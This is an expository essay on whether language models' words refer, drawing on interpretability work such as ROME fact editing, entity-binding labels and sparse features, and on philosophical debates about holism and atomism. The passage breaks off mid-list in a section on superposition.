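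Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. They tested this by changing the model's parameters. Their method, ROME, treats one matrix in a feed-forward network as a memory that returns a stored vector, the *value*, when it receives another vector, the *key*. To make the model say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, they:

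1. Find the key by averaging the vectors that reach the matrix at the end of "Pierre Curie" in various short texts.
2. Search for a value that makes the model complete "Pierre Curie's area of work is" with "medicine", while changing its completions of "Pierre Curie is a" as little as possible.
3. Change the matrix so that this key returns this value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

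The edited model wrote that Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Meng and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, the model preferred the false answer to the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For related subjects that the edit should have left alone, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning also inserted the false statements, but the model then preferred the true answer for related subjects only 40.4% of the time.

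Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues from such edits that models can have *tacit knowledge*, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes internal structures that guide what the system does, even if the rule isn't written down anywhere inside it. Behaving as the rule requires isn't enough. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly might be using the ears or the pupils, and we can't tell which from its correct answers. In another edit, Meng and colleagues changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and it then described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Budding takes such results as preliminary evidence that an internal structure guides many of the model's answers about the tower.

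The results support the claim that some internal states have a stable role tied to one entity, because the edit affected many sentences about Curie but not those about Millikan. The role was limited, though. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. If the model used a single internal record for every mention of the Space Needle, one edit should have been enough.

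The second step of the edit preserves the model's description of what kind of thing the subject is. So when the edited model still seems to be writing about Curie, this is partly because the researchers designed the edit to have that result.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether successfully editing a fact confirms that researchers have found where the model stores it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they used Meng and colleagues' tracing method to measure how much information about it each layer carried, then tried editing the fact at various layers.

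Hase and colleagues found that tracing results barely predicted where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual layer for ROME in the model they tested, edits worked slightly less well on facts with stronger traces there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits succeeded at nearly every layer they tried, even when tracing placed the fact somewhere else. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and in the version of the experiment most favourable to tracing, the tracing results explained only about three more percentage points of the variation.

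Hase and colleagues suggest that layers add information as the model processes a text, so an edit to one layer can override what several others contribute. They don't conclude that tracing is useless. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, but not where an edit will change the model's answer.

This weakens one argument for mechanistic grounding. Suppose a philosopher claims that "Pierre Curie" refers to Curie because of a state in a particular layer, and cites as evidence that editing this layer changes what the model writes about him. If an edit several layers away works just as well, the success of the first edit is no reason to single out that layer. The philosopher needs evidence of what the unedited model does, such as results from tracing.

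Beckmann and Queloz report that several later studies support the view that unedited models usually retrieve facts at the subject's name, but that attention heads retrieve some facts too. Claude 3.5 uses at least two pathways to complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In one, the words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely, including football. In another, "Michael Jordan" makes basketball more likely and suppresses the alternatives. The two together produce the correct answer, but only the second depends on Jordan's name.

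### Keeping two people apart

These facts were in the training text, but a user can introduce someone the model has never encountered, such as Biscuit, the cat in the letter. A model could copy her name without having a state about her. Beckmann and Queloz describe a mechanism that can do this, the *induction head*. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared in a text, one attention head marks "Jordan" as having followed "Michael". When "Michael" appears again, another head finds the mark and makes "Jordan" more likely. The mechanism works equally well on random tokens, so it doesn't need to track a person.

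Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found something closer to tracking. They gave LLaMA-30b short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and asked which city each person lived in. To answer "Bangkok" for Bob, the model has to connect him with Thailand rather than France. The pairings are new, so the model can't have stored them in its parameters during training.

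Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a kind of label to the activations of each pair. If a is a country and k is the number of its pair, the activation at the country's name is:

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here f(a) depends on the country and b(k) is the label, which is the same for every country in that position. The activations at people's names have the same form, with labels of their own. By subtracting average activations for the first pair from those for the second, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels. They could then swap the labels without changing the names or countries. If the proposal is right, swapping only the countries' labels should make the model put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, and swapping the people's labels as well should restore the correct answers. They tested this on 100 texts:

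| Change to the activations | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's labels | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Replacing the estimated difference with random vectors left accuracy at 0.97 or above. The recovery in the last row is especially convincing because a change that merely damaged the model would do more harm when applied twice.

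Feng and Steinhardt found such labels in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also found a question-answering task that the model solved differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) limits the result further. It tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten tasks, and found that retrieving items by their position works well at the beginning and end of a list but is unreliable in the middle. Two other mechanisms, which give sharper signals, compensate for this. The experiment in the table could not have detected the problem because it used only two pairs, which have no middle.

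The first person in any text gets the same label, so the label itself isn't about Alice. But within a text, it lets the model connect the right facts with the right person, and it could do the same for Biscuit. This is good evidence that models can do more than copy a new name, and it fits the teleosemanticist's suggestion that training selects a general ability to track new things.

### A feature for one bridge

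Some states seem to be specific to one entity. In interpretability research, a *feature* is a direction in a model's activation space that responds to something a human can describe. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a study by Templeton and colleagues, who trained a second network to break down the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They tested it in three ways:

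- *Sensitivity.* The feature responded to the bridge under different descriptions, in different languages and even in images.
- *Specificity.* It responded most strongly only when the input concerned this bridge, and at most weakly to similar bridges or other landmarks in San Francisco.
- *Causal effect.* When the researchers amplified it, the model kept returning to the bridge. Asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's, it answered with the bridge itself.

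The feature responds to descriptions and images, which is evidence that it doesn't merely detect a string of letters. It is therefore better evidence of a stable role for one entity than the latitude probes, which decode a property that many places have.

The causal test is less impressive than the label swap. Amplifying the feature made the model mention the bridge where it was irrelevant. We would expect this if the feature stood for the bridge, but also if it only made the topic more likely to come up. A more demanding test would be to ask the model where the bridge is, replace this feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge, and check that the model answers "New York" while everything else it says about bridges stays the same.

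A feature can also affect what a model says about an entity without representing that entity. Beckmann and Queloz mention features that track how confident a model is in its knowledge of an entity. Such a feature might respond to both Pierre Curie and the Golden Gate Bridge and affect whether the model answers questions about them, but it wouldn't represent either one.

### Three tiers of understanding

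Beckmann and Queloz give the most favourable interpretation of these findings. They take from Wittgenstein the idea that one kind of understanding consists in seeing connections, and argue that language models have it in three forms:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this for descriptions, languages and images.
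- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features to one another, as when a model connects Marie Curie with physics. It may also involve keeping track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with the board.
- *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of memorised facts with a rule that connects them.

Their best example of principled understanding is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13. At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get almost all the new sums right too. Nanda and colleagues found that it was treating each number as an angle on a circle and adding numbers by combining rotations. They confirmed this by disabling the parts of the network that carried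 out these steps and, separately, everything else.

Beckmann and Queloz don't claim that models understand as people do. Large models often reach an answer by many rough methods at once, and even Othello-GPT seems to rely partly on local rules that apply only after a disc lands on a particular square. Beckmann and Queloz argue that people need simple principles because our working memory is small, and that a system without this limit may not need them in order to understand.

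If Beckmann and Queloz are right, a model's states serve some of the functions that concepts serve in people, which is a better basis for reference than a list of stored replies. But their account is about understanding, and the case of the student Luke showed that a speaker can refer to Peano while understanding almost nothing about him.

### Why a causal role is not enough

The addition network is small enough to show what is missing. We usually take its token "55" to stand for the number 55. Suppose instead that every numeral stands for double its usual number, modulo 113. Then "55" stands for 110, "71" stands for 142 − 113 = 29, and "13" stands for 26. The sentence "55 + 71 = 13" then means that 110 + 29 = 26, which is also true modulo 113. Every other correct sum stays true in the same way, and the plus sign keeps its usual meaning.

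This is the permutation argument again, applied to a network whose method researchers have worked out in detail. The doubled scheme fits every activation, rotation and experiment as well as the ordinary scheme does. Experiments have shown how the network adds, but they can't show whether "1" stands for one or two. The obvious reason to prefer the ordinary scheme comes from the history of the numerals, which the researchers who wrote the training sums used in the ordinary way.

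Beckmann and Queloz retell a story by the AI researcher Kenneth Li that makes the same point about an object. You and a friend play Othello indoors, calling out your moves, while a crow listens outside the window. One day the crow starts calling out legal moves. You find that it has laid out two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your board. When you rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new arrangement.

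Your experiment shows that the crow uses the seeds to choose its calls. Now suppose that, by coincidence, two neighbours across the road have been playing exactly the same game, out of the crow's hearing. The seeds match both boards. You would naturally say they represent yours, because the crow has been listening to you, but you couldn't have learned this by moving the seeds. You need a principle, such as that a state represents the thing it carries information about, and you need to find out where the crow's information came from.

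Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for referential grounding would provide such a principle. The experiments bear on these conditions to different degrees. A successful probe is evidence that a state carries information, and an intervention can show that the model uses the state. Neither shows what training selected the state to do, because that is a fact about the past. Rhee therefore considers findings about features and stored facts to be indirect evidence that supports at most a derivative kind of reference, which models get from human language.

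The experiments are more informative if history has already narrowed down the possible referents. For "They met in Paris", history leaves a French city and a town in Texas. Researchers could take the activation at "Paris" from a conversation about Texas, insert it into this sentence, and prompt the model for the country where the meeting took place. If its answer was the United States, and was France when they instead inserted an activation from a conversation about the Louvre, the model would have a state that selects between the two places. None of the experiments above tests this directly, but the label swap shows that such a test is feasible.

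### Two readings of the same data

An interpretationist who follows Lewis can use all these results, since Lewis counted the facts about Karl's brain among the evidence. Chalmers offers a way to sort them by distinguishing standing attitudes, such as the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person has even when asleep, from attitudes active at a given moment. He suggests that a neural network's parameters would encode the standing attitudes and its activations the active ones. Editing the fact about Pierre Curie would then be like changing a standing belief, and swapping the labels for Alice and Bob would be like changing an active belief about their addresses.

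The interpretationist still has to decide whether "Pierre Curie" in the edited model refers to Curie, about whom the model now has a false belief, or to some physician. As long as the model still says mostly true things about Curie, the better interpretation is that it is mistaken about him. But suppose researchers edited one fact after another until everything the model said using the name fitted Lister. The interpretationist might then conclude that the name had come to refer to Lister. An externalist would say that it still referred to Curie and that nearly everything the model said about him was now false. They could agree about every parameter and activation in the model, so another experiment on it wouldn't settle their dispute.

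If she follows Davidson instead, she can consider behaviour alone. She would treat the edited model as a new speaker and interpret it from what it writes. The edits would matter to her only because they change what it writes, so she could ignore which layer the researchers had altered.

An instrumentalist would say the experiments show how a model produces its sentences. The truth theory for those sentences contains the axiom that "Pierre Curie" refers to Pierre Curie, before and after the edit. The edit changes which sentences the model is likely to produce, but it doesn't change what would make them true.

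A realist can reply that positing reference now helps us predict something outside the truth theory, as positing atoms helped physicists predict Brownian motion. If "the Golden Gate Bridge" and a description of the bridge in another language stand for the same thing, we might expect the model to process them with a common state, and Templeton and colleagues found one. Williams could not clearly find this sort of independent success for reference.

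But the prediction depends only on the two expressions having the *same* referent. A permuted scheme in which both refer to the Eiffel Tower yields the same prediction. So the finding gives some support to treating sameness of reference as more than a convenience, but doesn't support one referent over another.

The instrumentalist can also point out that theory and mechanism match only loosely. A truth theory needs only one axiom for "the Space Needle", which applies wherever the name occurs in a sentence. GPT-2 XL needed separate edits for sentences that put the tower first and sentences that put the city first, and Claude combined several pathways to name Michael Jordan's sport. If internal states do fix what a name refers to, they may not do so with one state per name.

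## Holism, atomism and meaning distributed across a network

*Holism* about a language model is the view that meaning belongs to the network as a whole, so that no word has its meaning alone. The mechanisms behind a name often involve many parts of the network at once, but storing information this way doesn't by itself support holism. A better argument for holism is based on how language models place words relative to one another.

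### How far words depend on one another

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, take their definition of holism from the philosopher Eli Dresner. According to Dresner, relations between all or many of a language's expressions are part of what makes those expressions mean what they do. *Atomists* hold that a word can have its meaning whatever other words mean, or whether they exist. *Molecularists* take a middle position, on which a word's meaning depends on a few other words. One can tell the views apart by imagining a language with words missing:

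- *Holism.* Suppose English had no words that meant what "cat" and "animal" do. The American philosophers Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, point out that, on one version of holism, no English word could then mean what "dog" does. On that version, knowing what "dog" means includes knowing that it excludes "cat" and goes with "animal".
- *Molecularism.* The meaning of "kill" might depend on "cause" and "die". If English lost "die", "kill" would no longer mean the same, but losing "cat" would make no difference to it.
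- *Atomism.* Suppose a language had only one word, "Paris", which people painted on signposts pointing to the city. An atomist can say that the word refers to Paris, although it has no other words to be related to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out an argument that many holists rely on:

1. Some of the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning.
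2. If some of them are part of its meaning, they all are.
3. So all the inferences people draw with a word are part of its meaning.

People infer "animal" from "squirrel", and further inferences connect "animal" with "koala" and "koala" with "Australia". If all these inferences help determine meaning, the meaning of every word depends on every other word. Atomists usually deny that inferences determine meaning at all. Molecularists hold that only some do, but they then have to say which ones, and Quine argued that there is no principled way to do this. Atomists avoid that problem, but the causal theories they usually rely on don't easily explain words like "quickly".

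### Spread-out codes and changing activations

People often run holism together with two claims about how networks work:

- *Distribution:* the state that carries a word's meaning involves many units of the network, and each unit helps to carry many meanings.
- *Context dependence:* the activation at a word depends on the text around it.

Both are largely true of language models, but neither implies holism. Distribution describes the *vehicle*, the numerical state that carries a meaning, not the meaning itself. Suppose a railway office uses a row of eight lamps to show a train's destination, with a different pattern for each city. No single lamp stands for Paris, and every lamp helps to show many cities. But the pattern for Paris would still stand for Paris even if the office closed every other route.

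Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, imagines someone printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild the words by combining them. The strips are parts of the printed words but not of their meanings.

Holism doesn't imply distributed representation either. A network could have one neuron for each word, and each neuron's meaning could still depend on its connections to all the others. Real networks combine local and distributed representations. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language* (Boleda, 2025) describes a translation system in which changing one neuron's activation turned a French verb from the past tense ("a appuyé") into the present ("appuie").

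Context dependence doesn't imply holism, because a word's referent can depend on context through a rule that doesn't involve the rest of the vocabulary. "I" always refers to whoever is speaking, and could do so in a language with no word for Paris. Similarly, the activation at "Paris" in the sentence about the Texas bus depends on the earlier word "Texas". An atomist can say that the model uses context to choose between two names that are spelled the same, and that neither name depends on any other word for its referent.

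### Words placed by their distances

The better argument for holism starts from the *distributional hypothesis*, which says that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings. Grindrod and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model that counts how often each word occurs near certain others:

| | Near "paws" | Near "bark" | Near "wing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 50 | 77 | 3 |
| "cat" | 48 | 4 | 2 |
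| "bird" | 0 | 10 | 47 |

Each row is a vector. One can measure the similarity of two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For these counts, the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when the two words share no surroundings. It is about 0.61 for "dog" and "cat", 0.21 for "dog" and "bird", and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird". The model places "dog" closer to "cat" than to "bird" using only word counts.

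Modern models learn their vectors by prediction and adjust them to context, but they still place words with similar meanings close together. Grindrod and colleagues conclude that these models treat meaning holistically in Dresner's sense, because they represent each word by its relations to other words rather than by a relation to the world.

This describes the models well, but it is weaker evidence about what gives words their meanings. A road atlas may contain a table that locates each city only by its distances from other cities, yet Paris would still be where it is if Kyoto had never been built. Likewise, a model may represent meanings by relations between words even if those relations don't constitute the meanings. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge that a word's meaning might determine which words appear around it, rather than the reverse. Grindrod also claims only that holism is the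 picture of meaning built into language models, and leaves open whether that picture is correct.

### The instability objection

The best-known objection to holism is that it makes meaning unstable. Suppose a woman learns that there are four elephants in the Seattle Zoo. She can now draw new inferences with "elephant". If all her inferences contribute to the word's meaning, that meaning has changed, and so has the meaning of every word connected with it. She could also never change her mind about whether dogs make good pets, because once she began to reject "Dogs make good pets", the sentence would no longer mean what it had meant when she accepted it. Likewise, two people could never disagree about the same claim.

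Fodor and Lepore also argue that inferences don't combine in the way meanings do. Suppose someone believes that brown cows are dangerous, but that brown things in general and cows in general are not. They would infer "dangerous" from "brown cow", but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. The meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of its parts, so it can't include everything the person infers from the phrase. The philosopher Ned Block has replied to arguments of this kind that a holist can count "dangerous if it is a cow" among the inferences from "brown", and the inferences then do combine.

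Holists usually answer the instability objection by saying that communication requires similar meanings, not identical ones. The woman's "elephant" means nearly what it meant yesterday. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this similarity is hard to explain without circularity. If two people mean nearly the same by "cat" because both believe that cats make good pets, they must already mean the same by "pet", which a holist has to deny unless they agree about everything else.

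A space of vectors seems to avoid the circle, because similarity can be measured as distance. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory of this kind for the brain, with patterns of neural activity as points in a space. Fodor and Lepore objected that similarity then depends on the choice of dimensions, since two points may be close together in one space and far apart in another. If the dimensions stand for properties such as blueness or height, the theorist also has to justify treating those properties as basic. Finally, a measure of distance within one person's space does not give the distance between a point in it and a point in someone else's.

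### Neighbours instead of coordinates

Grindrod and colleagues reply that the dimensions of a language model's space don't stand for basic meanings, so nobody has to decide which meanings are basic. In the simple model, the dimensions are counts of nearby words. In a neural network, they usually have no interpretation. Researchers can decide how many dimensions to use by testing how well the resulting models perform.

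More importantly, on their view, a word's coordinates don't represent its meaning. Its neighbours do. If one rotates the whole space, every coordinate may change while all the distances stay the same. Neighbours can also be compared between spaces with different numbers of dimensions. Suppose one model gives each of four names two numbers, and another gives each name three:

| Name | First model | Second model | The other names, nearest first (same in both) |
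|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | "Lyon", "Osaka", "Kyoto" |
| "Lyon" | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | "Paris", "Osaka", "Kyoto" |
| "Osaka" | (4, 3) | (2, 6, 9) | "Kyoto", "Lyon", "Paris" |
| "Kyoto" | (4, 4) | (2, 6, 11) | "Osaka", "Lyon", "Paris" |

The distance from "Paris" to "Osaka" is √(4² + 3²) = 5 in the first model and √(2² + 6² + 9²) = 11 in the second. The distance from "Paris" to "Lyon" is 1 in the first and 3 in the second, so the second space isn't an enlarged copy of the first. But every name has the same neighbours in the same order in both models, so on the neighbour view, they represent the four names alike.

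This answers the objection about comparing spaces, but only because both spaces contain the same names. One can check that "Lyon" is near "Paris" in each model by looking for the same strings of letters. To compare an English model with a Japanese one, someone would first have to match the English words to the Japanese words.

The table also shows how little neighbours reveal about reference. Swapping "Paris" with "Kyoto" and "Lyon" with "Osaka" throughout the first and last columns gives the same table with its rows in a different order. If someone erased the names and kept only the pattern of neighbours, nobody could tell which point belonged to Paris and which to Kyoto. A large vocabulary is unlikely to be so symmetrical, but the permutation argument works without symmetry, since we can reinterpret the relations as well as the names.

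To see how far neighbours change as a language grows, Grindrod and colleagues built a model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then added an Ernest Hemingway story of under 1,500 words and rebuilt it. Every similarity score they list for "know" changed slightly (its cosine with "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528), but its nine nearest neighbours stayed the same, in the same order. "Glass" changed much more. Stein uses the word twice, and its neighbours in the first model included "chandeliers" and "prisms". Hemingway's story, set in a café, uses it five times, and its neighbours in the second model included "saucer", "waiter" and "table".

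They repeated the comparison on a larger scale with Word2vec, a small neural network that learns vectors by predicting missing words. They trained it on 143 million words of Wikipedia, then trained another copy on the same text plus 21 million words from a philosophy encyclopedia. The eight nearest neighbours of "can" kept their order. "Atomism" occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia, and its nearest neighbours changed noticeably, with "stoics" and "metaphysics" among the new ones.

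These results show that a change to one word needn't disturb the rest, so the strongest form of the instability objection fails against the neighbour view. They don't show how stable a typical word is, because the report covers only a handful of words. Word2vec also starts from random numbers, so it gives different results each time even on the same text, and chance may account for some of the changes in the larger comparison.

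A critic can still ask how many neighbours two people must share to understand each other. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that understanding comes in degrees. If a guest says he likes peas but then dislikes the marrowfat peas you serve, the two of you meant slightly different things by "peas". Most such differences go unnoticed. The suggestion is plausible for "peas" but harder to accept for names. Someone who has never visited Omaha may share almost none of a resident's associations with the name, but can still ask the resident a question about Omaha.

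### Do different models end up alike?

Researchers had begun to compare the internal spaces of different networks long before chatbots. In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published a comparison of small networks that classified colours, some with different numbers of units. They measured the distances between each network's internal states and checked whether these distances were correlated across networks. Networks that had learned the same task were similar by this measure, although their individual units were not comparable.

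In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much bolder *Platonic representation hypothesis*. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even when they differ in design, training data, or whether they process text or images. If this is right, the distances between words in a language model may reflect more than patterns of word use in its training text.

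Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that making networks deeper or wider can raise their similarity scores even if the networks haven't become more alike in any interesting way. The researchers corrected for this with a *permutation test*, which shuffles the data to measure how high a score chance alone would produce. This removed most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the spaces. The models still matched in which items were close neighbours, including when one model processed text and the other images, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. The two small models in the table differ in the same way.

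*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that sharing neighbours is a much weaker form of agreement than the convergence that the Platonic hypothesis claims. It also argues that overall similarity disappears partly because of a detail of the correction. Researchers often compare many layers of two models and keep the highest score, and correcting that maximum can remove the effect by itself. On this account, nobody yet knows whether the overall shapes converge.

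In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors for passages of text from one model's space into another's without using any matched pairs. This would be impossible for the four names in the table, because their pattern can be matched to itself in two ways. The success of the translation suggests that the patterns in real models are distinctive enough to show which vector in one model corresponds to which in another.

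This is encouraging for the neighbour view, because if separately trained models give words the same neighbours, those words can have similar meanings across models in the sense that Grindrod and colleagues need. But the comparisons are all between models. Even perfect agreement between two models would leave open what their words refer to, and Newman's objection to shared structure applies to two matching spaces just as it does to one.

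### Does reference shift when the network changes?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and therefore usually its activations. If "Paris" referred to the city only because of the exact position of its vector, the name might refer to something else after every update. The neighbour view avoids this problem for meaning because it lets small changes make little difference to what a word means. Reference can't work in quite the same way, because a name that refers to something only *similar* to Paris doesn't refer to Paris.

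In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) use the sentence "Nixon is dead" to show that similarity of meaning can't replace reference in a theory of truth. A theory of meaning ought to imply that the sentence is true if and only if Nixon is dead. If the theory assigned to "is dead" only a range of properties similar to being dead, it could count the sentence as true while Nixon was still alive, since lying in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead. The argument doesn't show that similarity of meaning is useless.

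Boleda notes a related difference between reference and the rest of meaning. The difference between "fast" and "swift" is subtle and hard to state, but two people with the same name are clearly distinct. One Elizabeth Blackburn is a Nobel laureate and another is a judge in Florida, so whether "Elizabeth Blackburn won the Nobel Prize" is true depends on which of them the speaker means. Vectors, however, can move by any amount. If fine-tuning moved the vector for "Paris" a tenth of the way towards the vector for "Lyon", the name would not come to refer to a place between the two cities.

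A holist can accept all this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a word's meaning from the facts that determine it, and points out that a change in those facts needn't change the meaning. In an election, for example, the result depends on every vote, but one person can usually change their vote without changing who wins. Similarly, a name's referent could depend on its relations to thousands of other words and still survive nearly every change to them. So holism about what determines reference doesn't imply that reference is unstable.

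Another option, which Block and Field have both defended, is to divide a word's meaning into a *narrow* meaning, which depends on the word's role in a person's thinking, and a *wide* meaning, which is closer to reference. Holism could then be true of narrow meaning only. Two people with different beliefs about Memphis could still disagree about its pork chops, because their sentences would have the same truth conditions. Fodor and Lepore asked what connects the two kinds of meaning. If they are independent, a word might have the narrow meaning of "water" and refer to the number four.

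The theories of reference already discussed imply different answers to that question, and so they differ on whether fine-tuning changes what a word refers to. If reference comes from the history of a word, ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change what "Paris" refers to, because it doesn't change where the word came from. If reference comes from what training selected a state to do, fine-tuning could change what the state represents by rewarding it for doing something new. An interpretationist would say the referent changes only if a different assignment of referents now makes better sense of the model as a whole. None of these theories implies that a word's referent changes whenever its neighbours do.

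A word's neighbours can change while its referent stays the same. In 2006, astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet. A model trained on later text may well place "Pluto" nearer to the names of other dwarf planets than a model trained on earlier text would. The name still refers to the same body, which is why it is correct to say that astronomers changed their minds about Pluto. The reverse happens in the Twin Earth case, where "water" has exactly the same neighbours in both models but, on an externalist view, refers to different liquids. Measuring neighbours before and after fine-tuning can therefore show that a model uses a word differently, but not that the word has a new referent.

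### Rhee's referential profiles

Rhee thinks even asking what one word refers to can be misleading, and criticises *referential atomism*, the preprint's term for the tendency to treat reference as basically a link between an isolated word and an isolated thing. Rhee doesn't deny that "Paris" refers to Paris, but thinks the picture of a word "hooking onto" an object leaves out most of what reference involves.

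Rhee proposes understanding reference through *referential profiles*, which are organised sets of abilities and tendencies that direct the use of an expression towards something. The profile for "Paris" includes distinguishing the city from others, drawing conclusions about it, recognising which claims about it need correcting, and continuing a conversation about it sensibly. It also includes emotional associations, since people may mention Paris with nostalgia or fear.

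People with different profiles can still talk about the same thing. Rhee compares them to students in a physics lesson. One pictures a diagram, another follows the algebra, and another remembers an experiment, but they can all answer questions about the same quantities. On this view, people can communicate without having identical thoughts, as long as they agree and correct one another enough to stay on a common subject. The view resembles the holist's appeal to similar meanings, but adds that people keep correcting one another.

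A language model has no memories of Paris, so Rhee looks for its profiles in the numbers. In one step of a network, output i is a weighted sum of the inputs:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

If input j rises by one unit while the other inputs stay the same, output i changes by the weight Wᵢⱼ. Each weight sets how strongly one number affects another, and no single weight means "Paris". Rhee suggests that a relation such as Paris being the capital of France is spread across a great many of these weights.

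Training sets the weights by comparing possible continuations with one another. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" a model gives "France" a probability of 0.7, "Texas" 0.2 and "fashion" 0.1, and the actual next word is "France". The slope of the loss with respect to each word's score is the word's probability, minus 1 if it is the actual next word, so the slopes are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training moves each score against its slope, raising the score of "France" and lowering the other two. Over many texts, the model learns which continuations suit which context. Rhee holds that this is how a model comes to select one profile of "Paris" in a question about capitals, another in a question about the Louvre, and a third in a sentence about Texas.

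This is a plausible account of competence with a word. It explains why a model that can use "Paris" well must do more than connect it with one object, and it fits the finding that models retrieve facts through several pathways. It is less convincing as an account of what makes "Paris" refer to Paris. Rhee describes reference as the convergence of many routes on an entity, but doesn't explain what makes them converge on Paris rather than Kyoto. Corrections don't settle that question either. "Paris is the capital of Germany" needs correcting because "Paris" refers to a city that isn't the capital of Germany, so the correction seems to depend on the reference rather than explain it.

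In Rhee's list, the profiles for capitals and for the Louvre concern Paris, France, while the profile for Texas concerns Paris, Texas. All three lead the model to different continuations, so a difference between profiles is not enough to establish a difference in referent.

The case of the student Luke suggests that a speaker doesn't need much of a profile to refer. Rhee could answer that the profile belongs to the community and that Luke borrows it. Rhee also accepts that a chain of earlier uses may connect a word with its referent. But then the chain determines the referent, and the profile explains only why the model uses the name as it does.

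Rhee's main argument for profiles is that people have to attribute reference from public use, because any link inside another person's mind is private. This doesn't show that reference consists in public use, just as diagnosing an infection by a fever doesn't show that the fever is the infection. The causal theorist's link also isn't private, since it consists of other people's recorded uses of the name. Interpretationists have a better reason to accept profiles as an account of reference, because they think the pattern of use helps determine the referent as well as reveal it.

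Rhee also argues that "Golden Gate Bridge" is a problem for atomism, because a model receives the name as several tokens and has to combine them into something that behaves like a single unit. But atomism doesn't require every token to have its own referent. An atomist can treat the whole name as one expression that refers to one bridge, however it is spelled. Rhee's criticism therefore applies to the view that each token refers separately, but not to the claim that a name could have its referent independently of other words.

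### Holism about evidence

Davidson was a holist too, but his claim about testing is holism about evidence, which is easy to confuse with holism about meaning. It allows the interpreter's finished theory to treat words one at a time. For example, the axiom "'Paris' refers to Paris" doesn't mention any other word.

An atomist can agree with Davidson that one has to interpret a model's words together, and still hold that each of them could have had its referent without the others. Similarly, a crossword solver who writes "Paris" becomes more confident when the letters fit the crossing words, and may change the entry if they don't. But if the clue asks for the capital of France, "Paris" is the right answer whatever the other clues are.

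The two kinds of holism are closer if we accept the exhaustion claim. On that view, no fact outside the theory of the whole language connects "Paris" with Paris, so the atomist can't identify anything the word would keep if the rest of the language disappeared. This still differs from the holism that Grindrod and colleagues find in language models, where a word's place depends on its distances from other words. Davidson's interpreter relies on when people hold whole sentences true. Two models could give "foggy" different neighbours, and the interpreter could still use the same theory for both if they treated every sentence, including "Paris is foggy", as true in the same circumstances.

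## Whether sparse features are the atoms of a model's meanings

Grindrod and colleagues base their case for holism on the fact that a model places each word by its distances from other words. Researchers have since found directions in activation space, called features, that seem to have meanings of their own, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If activations are sums of such features, a word's meaning may be a combination of basic meanings, and its distances from other words may be a by-product of that combination.

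### Three cities in two dimensions

A space has only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. *Superposition* is the storing of more features than dimensions, using directions that overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. With cities in place of colours, a model could use three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

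- Paris: (1, 0)
- Kyoto: (−0.5, 0.87)
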